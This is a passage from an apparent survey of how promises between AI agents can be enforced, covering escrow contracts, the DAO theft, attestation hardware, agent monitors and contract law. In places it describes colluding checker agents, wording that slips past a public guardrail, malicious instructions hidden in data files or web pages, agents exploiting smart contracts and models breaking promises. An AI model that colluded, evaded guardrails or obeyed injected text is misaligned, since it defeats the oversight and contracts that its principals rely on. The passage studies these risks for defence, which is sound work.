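Agents may also want to keep facts private until they know the other side will reciprocate. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* introduces devices that reveal private information only under chosen conditions, and identifies when they can lead to efficient agreements without a mediator. For example, a buyer's device could reveal the buyer's true budget only to a seller whose device had committed to splitting the gain. The seller would still need assurance that the revealed budget was real.

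Agents that can read each other's code may also cooperate against a third party. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggest limiting what such agents can learn about each other. If a judge model and one party to a contract could read each other's code, they could commit to a false verdict and split the proceeds.

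## Smart contracts and escrow

An agent's disclosed code reassures its partner only if the owner can't replace that code afterward. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules, offers this guarantee for those assets. Many computers run the program on the same inputs and reach the same result, so nobody who controls just one of them can change the outcome.

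### Paying the fine in advance

In the prisoner's dilemma with the 1.5 fine, two selfish agents who can refuse to pay will sign the contract, defect and keep their money. Escrow prevents them from refusing by placing assets beyond their reach until some condition holds.

1. Each agent sends 1.5 to the smart contract. If only one deposit has arrived by a deadline, the contract sends it back and the agents play the original game.
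2. Each agent cooperates or defects.
3. The contract releases the 3 units according to what each agent did.

| What happened | Released to A | Released to B | Final payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1, −1 |
| Only A defected | 0 | 3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only B defected | 3 | 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defected | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs match those under the automatic fine, so cooperating is again better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, and nobody has to pursue the defector for money. Selfish agents will also agree to deposit, for the same reason they would sign the contract with the automatic fine.

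Escrow keeps judgment-proof agents out of the contract. The deposit has to exceed 1, the gain from defecting, so an agent that owns only 0.8 can't post enough. Its partner learns this before the game, whereas a partner relying on a fine would find out only when it tried to collect.

### The oracle problem

The contract can release the money correctly only if it has an accurate record of the moves. If the moves are transfers on the same blockchain, the blockchain already records them. Two agents exchanging one digital token for another don't need deposits, because a smart contract can combine both transfers in a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. Instant swaps in CT-Bench worked similarly, and pairs using them did well without any contract.

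A blockchain has no record of whether the billing agent wrote muddled code, so an outside reporter, called an oracle, has to supply that information.

The agents could try to do without one by having the contract release the deposits only when both sign off. A cheated cooperator could then refuse to sign, and the defector would lose its 1.5, but the cooperator would lose its own 1.5 too. Once the game is over, a selfish cooperator does better by signing, so its threat to refuse isn't credible and the deposits don't deter defection. The defector could also refuse to sign until the cooperator gave up part of its deposit.

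An oracle avoids this standoff, but agents can gain by bribing it. Suppose A defects, B cooperates, and A pays the oracle to report the reverse. The contract sends all 3 units to A, which ends with 1.5 minus the bribe. Cooperating would have given it −1, so A gains from any bribe below 2.5. An oracle serving 1,000 such contracts could collect nearly 2,500 by lying in all of them at once. A deposit larger than this could deter it, but someone would have to judge whether it had lied. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a mediator who vouches for agents' software could take bribes without risk, because no single agent could prove the cheating.

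ERC-8004, the standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, includes a Validation Registry meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the work with its own money at stake, supply a cryptographic proof, or rely on a signed statement from special hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

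### What a deposit costs

Money in escrow earns nothing for its owner. If an agent could otherwise earn 10% a year, a deposit of 1.5 costs it only about 0.01 for a one-month job. But the deposit has to grow with the gain from cheating. If the billing agent could gain 100 by selling customer records, the deposit would have to exceed 100 and would cost over 0.8 a month. That is more than three times the 0.25 profit per job that kept the agent careful when it expected repeat business.

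An unreliable oracle makes the necessary deposit even larger, just as an unreliable judge makes the necessary fine larger. The agent also needs a separate deposit for each partner it serves at the same time, whereas a single reputation can secure all its dealings. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that an agent can put up as collateral.

The parties also have to write their terms as code, with no judge to supply what they left out. The program still runs in cases they didn't plan for, and the result may be one that neither party intended. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of the promised peas, a court would probably excuse a farmer whose crop a hurricane had destroyed, but a smart contract that checks only whether the peas arrived by Tuesday would take the farmer's deposit.

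### The DAO

The best-known case of such a gap is The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in April 2016. It had no managers or employees. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. More than 18,000 token holders put in about 11.5 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The fund's published terms gave its code priority over any explanation in ordinary language.

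Investors who disagreed with the majority could move their share into a new fund. The program sent the ether before reducing the investor's balance. If the recipient was also a program, it could respond to the payment by requesting the same withdrawal again while the old balance was still recorded. An investor with 100 ether could therefore withdraw 100 repeatedly.

On June 17, 2016, an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund, into a new fund. Every payment followed the code. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that taking the ether was a legitimate use of a feature the terms allowed. Volunteers then used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety.

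The fund's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed that the people running the network's computers ignore any transaction that would move it. They dropped the plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to a cheap attack. The alternative was to rewrite the ledger to move the ether to a new contract, where investors could withdraw it.

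The developers put this to a vote in July, weighted by each voter's ether. Holders of about 5.5% of all ether voted, and 87% of the ether voted was in favor of the change, with about a quarter of that support coming from one address. The vote was not binding, since each operator chose which version of the software to run. On July 20, most of them adopted the rewritten ledger. A minority objected that a contract is worthless if people can undo its results. They kept running the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether they had taken. Both blockchains were still running in 2026.

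The investors had relied on one enforcer, the code, and recovered their money through another, the community of people who ran it. The community could overrule the code only because enough of its members cared about the theft, which had taken about 4% of all the ether in existence. Nobody would call a vote over an escrow of 1.5 ether, so the code's result is final for small agreements. Even large losses aren't always reversed. In 2017, a bug froze about 500,000 ether in digital wallets made by the company Parity, and a vote the following year went against restoring it. A community that can return stolen ether could also take an honest party's deposit.

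Many smart contracts now depend on another enforcer, the company that issues the currency they hold. AI agents mostly pay each other in USDC, a stablecoin, or token that a company issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer can freeze the tokens at any address, including that of an escrow contract, so two agents who put USDC in escrow are trusting the issuer as well as the code. After a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, freezes caught about $3 billion of the roughly $6.3 billion affected, including more than $2.3 billion in stablecoins, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026).

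### Commitment devices for AI agents

Sun and colleagues proposed that AI agents use blockchains and related cryptography as decentralized commitment devices, which let an agent bind itself without relying on one trusted party. They pointed out that much research on cooperation between AI agents takes commitment for granted, assuming that agents run the code they disclose or that a central mediator is honest even when it could profit from cheating. Most of the team worked for organizations that build or invest in blockchains, so they had a professional interest in the proposal. They ran no experiments but called for researchers to test cooperative agents on real blockchains, where bots already compete for large sums.

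They also acknowledge the limits of these devices. An agent could prove cryptographically that it ran the program it had committed to, but in 2023 such proofs made running even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower. Most real systems therefore let the program run, watch for violations and penalize them afterward. This fails when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth far more than the penalty, such as a forfeited deposit. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which exploiting such a mismatch caused a $20 million loss.

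The people who run a blockchain can also exploit the agents using it. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can see them before they take effect and insert others just before or after them for profit. If two agents played the prisoner's dilemma by sending their moves openly to a blockchain, this operator could see one agent's move in time to sell it to the other. The operator might also omit or delay a transaction. If an escrow contract returns the deposits unless it receives a report of a breach by noon, a defector could keep its deposit by paying the operator to hold the report past noon.

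### What agents use in 2026

Today's agent standards mainly cover payment and identity. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists x402 from Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, and the Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa. x402 carries by far the most traffic. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment authorization, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the fee. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that x402 helps an agent pay, while registries such as ERC-8004 help the other party decide whether to trust it.

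Neither standard provides escrow. An x402 facilitator passes the buyer's payment to the seller and never returns it, so a buyer that receives useless data has no deposit to claim.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain in the 280 days to June 23, 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. The number of payments looks like strong evidence of adoption. The paper then traced where the money came from and where it went.

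| Type of payment | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: the payer paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed loop | 21.2% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of accounts | 63.8% |
| Not traced to either pattern | 15.0% |

Some of the internal payments may be a legitimate platform's bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of strangers trading with each other. The fictitious payments accounted for 54% of the value. That leaves at most $20.3 million of independent trade, of which only $187,861 could be traced to a service that the researchers could name. The network fees for all the counted payments came to an estimated $356,000 or so, which the facilitators paid, so inflating the total costs the payer almost nothing.

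Sellers have also been slow to find customers. In June 2026, a catalog of paid services had 25,163 listings on Base, which led to only 811 separate accounts. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Ling and colleagues measured payments, not contracts that hold deposits and judge performance. Their figures are evidence that agents can send money over a blockchain, but they don't tell us much about whether escrow makes agents keep promises.

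### Stopping the agent instead

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose that a monitor outside the agent end its run when it exceeds its terms, with no deposit or blockchain. They cite an incident in late 2025 in which two agents in a research system asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

An Agent Contract specifies the task's input and output, the tools the agent may use, its budgets for time and other resources, the criteria for success, and the events that end the run. After each action, a monitor adds up what the agent has consumed and halts it if the total passes a limit. When an agent hires others, their combined budgets can't exceed its own. A language-model agent often exists for a single task, which makes it an extreme case of a judgment-proof party, because nothing remains to sanction afterward. Ye and Tan chose halting for this reason.

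In one experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed solutions to 70 programming problems. With a contract, they used an average of 3,461 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), 90% fewer than the 34,606 they used without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Token use without a contract varied greatly between problems, so a few problems with very high use probably account for much of the reduction. Agents under the contract could also see how much budget remained and were allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of halting.

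In another experiment, the monitor stopped an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. The agent could exceed its budget because a monitor receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop one midway.

The monitor can count tokens without an oracle because every call passes through it, but judging the quality of the work is as hard as before. Halting the agent doesn't help a customer left with a half-finished feature, and a company can't install a monitor on another company's agent. The monitor protects an owner from its own agent, as long as the agent can't obtain computing power that the monitor doesn't track.

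### Agents that find flaws in the code

Smart contracts hold more than $100 billion in assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Anyone, including AI agents, can examine the code that controls these assets. Several teams have tested in simulation how well agents find and exploit flaws in it.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, found that three models could together have taken up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Agents also found two previously unknown flaws in 2,849 recently deployed contracts. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent scored 43.7% at exploiting flawed contracts and 23.4% at repairing them.

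The best agent in OpenAI's benchmark exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws, but agents did worse in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), which tested them on 22 incidents too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, yet none of 110 attempts at theft succeeded. The models dated from February 2026 or earlier, so the result may understate what agents can do now.

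Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that one platform offering rewards for reports of flaws received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December, though many such reports are invalid or duplicates. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, now require a payment of one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they consider for a reward.

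A flaw in the smart contract can make defection more profitable than it would be with no contract. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma finds a way to empty the escrow. It can defect while its partner cooperates, recover its own deposit of 1.5 and take its partner's. It ends with 1.5 instead of the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation, a gain of 2.5. Defecting without a contract would have gained it 1.

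Losing the deposit doesn't deter an agent from looking for a flaw, because an agent that finds nothing can still cooperate and get its money back. If each deposit is D, the chance of finding a flaw is p, and the search costs s, then searching pays when

p(D + 1) > s.

The usual answer to a stronger temptation is a larger deposit, but that also makes the search more attractive. Greater capability probably raises p and lowers s, and both changes work against the contract.

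The partner can also search the code for flaws before depositing. Two equally capable agents might both be satisfied with a short contract that has held large sums safely for years. A weaker agent can rely less on its own search, and the stronger one may have written the contract with a flaw that the weaker one would miss.

A flaw in a smart contract often cannot be fixed after deployment. Of the 541 real thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 involved contracts that someone had the power to upgrade. If someone can upgrade a contract, the parties must trust that person with their deposits.

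An attacker can also target whoever is allowed to give the code instructions, instead of the code itself. In the Binance theft, the attacker appears to have started from an engineer's laptop, and the company's own systems then signed the withdrawals. The National found no evidence that AI played a part. An AI agent with a wallet can also sign payments, so a rival that takes control of the agent doesn't need to find a flaw in the escrow.

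Limiting what any one key can do is one way to reduce the damage if it is stolen. Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3 told Ng that the important difference will be between systems where a stolen key can drain everything and those where it can only pause operations. A pause-only key would also be safer in an escrow contract, but its holder could still keep both deposits locked and demand payment to release them.

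## Hardware that attests what an agent is running

A blockchain can hold a short program that nobody can replace, but it can't practically run a large language model. An agent's model usually runs on computers that its owner controls or rents, so a partner has to trust the owner about which model is running and what instructions it received.

Some processors can supply better evidence. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. Phones use enclaves to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them out as confidential computing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organizations used confidential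 computing in production and 57% said they were testing it.

### Measure, sign and check

Suppose two companies want to play the prisoner's dilemma with Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. They have no shared computer to compare the programs, so each company runs its own copy in an enclave.

1. Measurement. As the program loads, the platform calculates a hash of it, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program produces a different hash.
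2. Signing. The platform issues a document containing this measurement and a second hash, which the program calculates from its input and output. The platform signs the document with a key that ordinary software can't reach, and certificates link the key to a manufacturer such as Intel or a cloud provider such as Amazon.
3. Checking. The other company verifies the signature, compares the measurement with one it has calculated from the published program, and confirms that the second hash matches the input and output it has seen.

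Each program then cooperates only if the other's measurement equals its own. The comparison is as fragile as before, since an extra space still changes the hash.

| Step | What it establishes | Whom it asks the partner to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Which program the platform loaded | The hardware and its built-in software, to measure correctly |
| Signing | That the statement came from a genuine platform | The manufacturer or cloud provider, to guard its keys and certify only genuine machines |
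| Checking | That the program is the expected one, and that this output came from it | Whoever examined the program's code for flaws |

An owner could also change its software and then reuse an old document. The partner can prevent this by sending a fresh random number that the next document must include. Forough and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which the owner returns an enclave to an earlier saved state. A program that keeps a list of its promises could then lose the latest one and still pass every check.

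### A guardrail that comes with a proof

Developers often say their agent has a guardrail, a filter that checks what the agent reads, writes and does. Someone using the agent over the internet can't see whether the developer skipped the filter, and the developer may not want to publish the agent's instructions. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to solve both problems.

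Their system first loads a public program containing the guardrail, and the platform measures that program. The developer's private agent loads afterward as secret input, so the measurement doesn't cover it. Everything the agent reads or writes passes through the public program. A user who checks the attestation learns that the guardrail handled the answer, but nothing else about the agent.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in an Amazon enclave and answering messages on Telegram. They then simulated a dishonest developer who changed a line of the guardrail (10 times), a byte of the attestation (100 times) or the agent's answer (100 times). The user's check caught every case. The researchers didn't try to break the enclave or fool the guardrail in these tests, so the results don't show that the whole system is hard to cheat.

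The guardrail and the agent took between 25% and 38% longer inside the enclave. The paper gives an average of 34%, though its four measurements average about 30%. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The enclave also needed a machine with more memory, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, which adds about $130 a month for an agent that runs continuously. That is a small expense for an agent that handles large payments, but too much for most sellers in the x402 catalog, who had earned little or nothing.

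Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should read or advertise their proof as a proof of safety. In their tests, the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe material. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can study it and find wording that gets past it. The public program could also have a flaw that lets the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting the private part to text that can't execute.

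In the experiment, both Llama Guard 3 and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services, so the attestation covered the code that sent requests to the models but not the models themselves. The Telegram version also left the user's question out of the signed document, so a developer could ask the agent something else and pass off the attested answer as a reply to the user's question. The full design prevents this by including the question.

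### The right model can still break its promise

An enclave can also hold the model. Nvidia's H100 chips extend the protected area to the graphics processors that run large models, and Forough and colleagues cite tests in which this reduced the chips' throughput by only 4% to 8%, mostly with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Cryptographic proofs could in theory work without special hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a think-tank article, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

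In CT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept almost every promise and Qwen-3-30B broke almost every one. An agent that could use attestation to verify which of the two it faced would know when to insist on an enforced contract. Attestation could also cover a model's instructions, so a partner could check whether the owner had told the model not to break a contract first. That instruction made breaches much rarer in Sajja and colleagues' tests.

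Even models with that instruction broke some contracts. A hash identifies a neural network but doesn't predict its behavior. Forough and colleagues point out that an enclave will faithfully run an agent with harmful goals, and that a model someone tampered with before loading passes attestation like any other.

A short program is different, because the partner can read it. If ten lines of code release a payment when a set of tests passes, attestation that those lines are running is good evidence that the payment will follow. An owner can put a neural network behind such a program, as the guardrail design does, so that the network proposes actions and the program blocks any that the contract forbids. The contract is then binding, but only over conduct the program can recognize, such as a payment above $500, and not over whether the billing agent writes clear code.

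Attestation also doesn't cover what the owner does outside the enclave. A company might promise that its agent won't bid against a partner's agent in an auction. The attested agent may be unable to bid, but the company can run a second agent elsewhere that does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner who carries out the program's decision by hand can ignore it.

The enclave therefore has to control whatever the promise concerns, for instance by holding the only key to a bank or cryptocurrency account. Even then, the owner can switch off the machine before a payment is due. Forough and colleagues note that enclaves don't protect against an operator who refuses to run them. Switching off the machine would also stop the owner from spending the money, so a selfish owner might not do it, but if it happened, the partner wouldn't get paid.

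### Agents that check each other

If two agents exchange attestations, each can refuse to deal until it has verified the other. Forough and colleagues compare several designs that do this.

| Design | What the agents check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | A fingerprint of each agent's full software configuration, including its model, before it joins a shared task | Whether evidence is still current after a long series of handovers |
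| AttestMCP | What a tool provider is entitled to offer, and who sent each message | Whether the message is true |
| CAEC | That both agents run verified software before they share memory | Works only on certain Arm processors |
| BlockA2A | Which code each agent runs, with a blockchain record of what it did | Whether the code ran correctly throughout |

AttestMCP addresses weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Across 847 attack scenarios, agents using MCP were 23% to 41% more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in their input than agents connected to similar tools without it. Authenticating the tool provider helps against impostors, but a genuine provider can still send a harmful instruction.

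Trust is harder to establish when agents delegate work. Suppose a company hires agent A to add a feature, A hires B to test it, and B hires C to check one part. A has verified B, and B has verified C, but the company has verified only A. Whether the company should trust C depends on whether it let A and B vouch for other agents, and on how recent each check was. Forough and colleagues found no enclave system that can pass trust along such a chain by itself.

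Attestations from all three agents would still not show that C did the job the company wanted. The agents pass the task along in ordinary language, and each one can misread or change it, so C could run exactly the software it declared and still do the wrong work.

### Attesting actions instead of code

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose checking what an agent does instead of which program it runs. They designed their system, AEGIS, for clusters of powerful computers that many research groups share. Their main concern is an agent with valid credentials that reads a malicious instruction in a data file and follows it. An attestation of the agent's code would still be correct, because the code has not changed.

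Before an agent starts, AEGIS ties it to a signed profile that lists the files it may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's file, network and program activity and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on the severity of a violation, the verifier slows the agent down, blocks its access to files, suspends it or ends its run.

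In tests on one machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway between two reports. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough to contain the secret key to a cryptocurrency account, which takes only 32 bytes. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but that is too few to estimate how often it would wrongly stop an honest agent.

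The researchers also switched off four of AEGIS's specialized checks, one at a time, in a simulation. Each time, AEGIS missed exactly one of the four attacks. This suggests that the checks fit these attacks closely and a new kind of attack might get through.

Two companies could use profiles like these as contract terms that set what an agent may access, and the verifier would keep the terms, observe conduct, judge breach and impose the penalty. AEGIS, however, assumes that the operating system, the monitor and the job scheduler are all trustworthy. On a research cluster, the institution runs these and has no reason to falsify the reports. But a company that runs the agent on its own computers controls the monitor that is supposed to report on it.

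Combining an agent's signed record of its actions with hardware attestation could reduce this problem. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares the record to a logbook that a flight crew writes, and the attestation to a sealed flight recorder. Its design links them by including a hash of the recorded outcome in the hardware's signed statement.

Sokolov tested four cases. The checker accepted a valid record, flagged a machine whose model measurement had changed, and rejected both an old statement and a forged outcome. The experiment used an emulated security chip and an invented record, so it tests the method but provides no real hardware protection. He says that hardware attestation does not remove the need for trust, because the parties must now trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the evidence. Even a logbook written by a genuine machine can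 leave things out.

### When the party to be bound owns the machine

Cloud enclaves mainly protect a customer's data from the cloud company's software and staff. A contract between agents often needs protection against the owner of the machine, who has the most to gain from breaking in and can work on it in private for months.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of widely used enclaves from Intel and AMD. The manufacturers responded that their products aren't guaranteed to resist such physical attacks. Forough and colleagues also say their analysis doesn't solve the risk of invasive physical attacks.

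A break-in is worth more to an owner who makes many agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner who shows a partner one program and runs another gains 1 per deal. If breaking into the machine costs 500, the owner needs more than 500 deals to profit. If cheating gained 100 per deal, six deals would be enough. The partner may also struggle to prove what happened, since the attestation would look genuine.

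One answer is to run both agents on a cloud company's machines, which neither party can open. Jin and colleagues do this and trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. They argue that developers who already use a cloud service don't need to trust anyone new. The cloud company then becomes the enforcer and, like the judge at a medieval trade fair, risks losing future fees if it cheats. That risk doesn't reassure a party negotiating with the cloud company's own agent.

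Another answer is to make tampering visible. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, instead of preventing it absolutely. He distinguishes commercial firms from better-equipped groups and states because they can mount very different attacks. Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody inspects the hardware, so this approach needs inspectors whom the owner will let in.

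### Chips that enforce agreements

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would carry out agreements themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that would monitor everything going in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the keys that sign the chip's statements and could also destroy the chip.

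The guarantee processor could verify claims for outsiders without revealing the underlying details. For example, each chip could issue a signed receipt for the computation it contributed to training a model. The processors could add up these receipts and confirm only that the total stayed below an agreed limit.

Such hardware could also block forbidden computations. Suppose two AI developers agree not to train any model above a certain size for six months. Each developer sets its chips to block larger training runs and cannot undo the setting until the six months are over, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. Each developer's chips attest to the other developer that the setting is in place, and each developer can make its commitment depend on the other's. Both could promise to renew well before the deadline, so that a developer planning to leave would give some warning.

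Chips like these would store the terms, monitor conduct, determine what counts as a breach and block it, so no one would need to collect a fine afterward. Petrie and colleagues describe options for who could change the rules, ranging from the owner alone to a group of states, and acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind could be abused.

States could still leave an agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. Using a simple model, Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would be stable if cheating gave a state at most a 75% chance of winning the race to dominate AI, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as the current balance of power.

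By a rough calculation, these numbers are close to the limit. If the balance of power is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as staying in the agreement. A state that was more confident of winning would cheat, so the agreement depends on detecting new chip factories and secret data centers quickly.

Rival states would have to be able to trust the guarantee processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the processors' design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. A separate problem is that older chips would keep running for years with few guarantees or none, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

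In 2026 this technology was still far from use. Ansari's April review classed chips that count and limit their own computation as needing further research, citing the lack of working prototypes. He repeats an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Some parts look achievable, since one design for built-in security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. H100 chips already contain counters that track their calculations, but Ansari considers these weak against a determined owner because they were meant for debugging.

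Better hardware also can't reveal why someone is running a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws. The chip performs the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, so enforcing a commitment to use the system only for defense would depend on someone finding out what the user did with the results.

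## Courts and the owners behind AI agents

Courts routinely determine what someone did and make them pay for it. They can already enforce many agreements that software makes, because the law treats the program's acts as those of the person or company using it. If the billing agent breaks a contract, the customer can sue the agent's owner. The court doesn't need control over the software as long as it can collect money from the owner.

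### A chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, bereaved customers who had already traveled could still apply for a reduced fare, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reductions after travel.

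Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction within a week of the first purchase. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

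The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on and loses money by. It awarded $650.88 for the overpayment, $36.14 in interest and $125 for the tribunal's fees, a total of $812.02. (The calculation contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favor. By the tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes, the overpayment was $670.88.)

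The tribunal also drew an adverse inference against Air Canada, meaning it assumed that the evidence Air Canada didn't provide would not have helped the airline's case. Air Canada was in the best position to show what the reduced fare would have been but gave no figure, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. An AI agent's owner often holds the only full log of what the agent did. If courts treat a missing log the same way, an owner can't avoid liability simply by withholding it, though the owner might still produce an altered one.

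The ruling is weak as a precedent. In a post to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analyzes the problem only superficially. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier law, which focused on pre-programmed tools. The case also concerned a careless statement to a person, not a broken contract between two agents.

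Even a sound ruling may deter little. Moffatt needed no lawyer and recovered the filing fee, so suing was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 16%, ignoring the time it took. But if the chatbot had misled ten customers by the same amount and only one had sued, the airline would have paid $812 after overcharging them by about $6,500. When damages cover only the victim's loss, the deterrence condition, qF > g, holds only if nearly every victim sues and wins.

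### Contracts that no person reads

When two agents make a deal, it may be that no person on either side has read the terms. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for US states to adopt, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the result. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts this rule in almost the same words.

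The drafters' commentary explains that the intention needed to form a contract comes from the people who program and use the machine. It describes an electronic agent as a person's tool, with "no independent volition of its own". The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 as a similar text for other countries to enact. It covers systems whose behavior is not predetermined and contracts written as computer code. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the Model Law supplements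 electronic-commerce laws that more than 100 jurisdictions have based on earlier UNCITRAL texts. It is binding only in countries that enact it.

Suppose the billing agent's owner sets a price of $5,000 for a feature, the agent quotes $50 by mistake, and the customer's agent accepts at once. The Uniform Act lets individuals undo certain errors they make when dealing with a machine, but it leaves a machine's own errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Under the UNCITRAL text, the owner is responsible for the quote. Under an optional article, however, the customer can't rely on the quote if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. This exception would probably cover a quote of $50 but not one of $4,500.

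The same article could help a buyer whose agent has been manipulated. A seller might hide text on its website telling any purchasing agent to pay ten times the listed price. The agent's acceptance would be genuine, but the seller would know that the buyer had not expected it.

Recent AI statutes have not changed the owner's central role. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point to two laws from 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Both refer to the risk that an advanced model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Yet AI systems have no legal duties, so a court must find a person or company to hold responsible.

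### Signed permissions as evidence

To hold an owner to a deal, the other side has to show that the owner's agent made it. The Uniform Act allows any form of proof. Its commentary mentions personal identification numbers and pairs of cryptographic keys. With a key pair, the owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A court can't exclude a record just because it is electronic, but it can give less weight to a weak security procedure.

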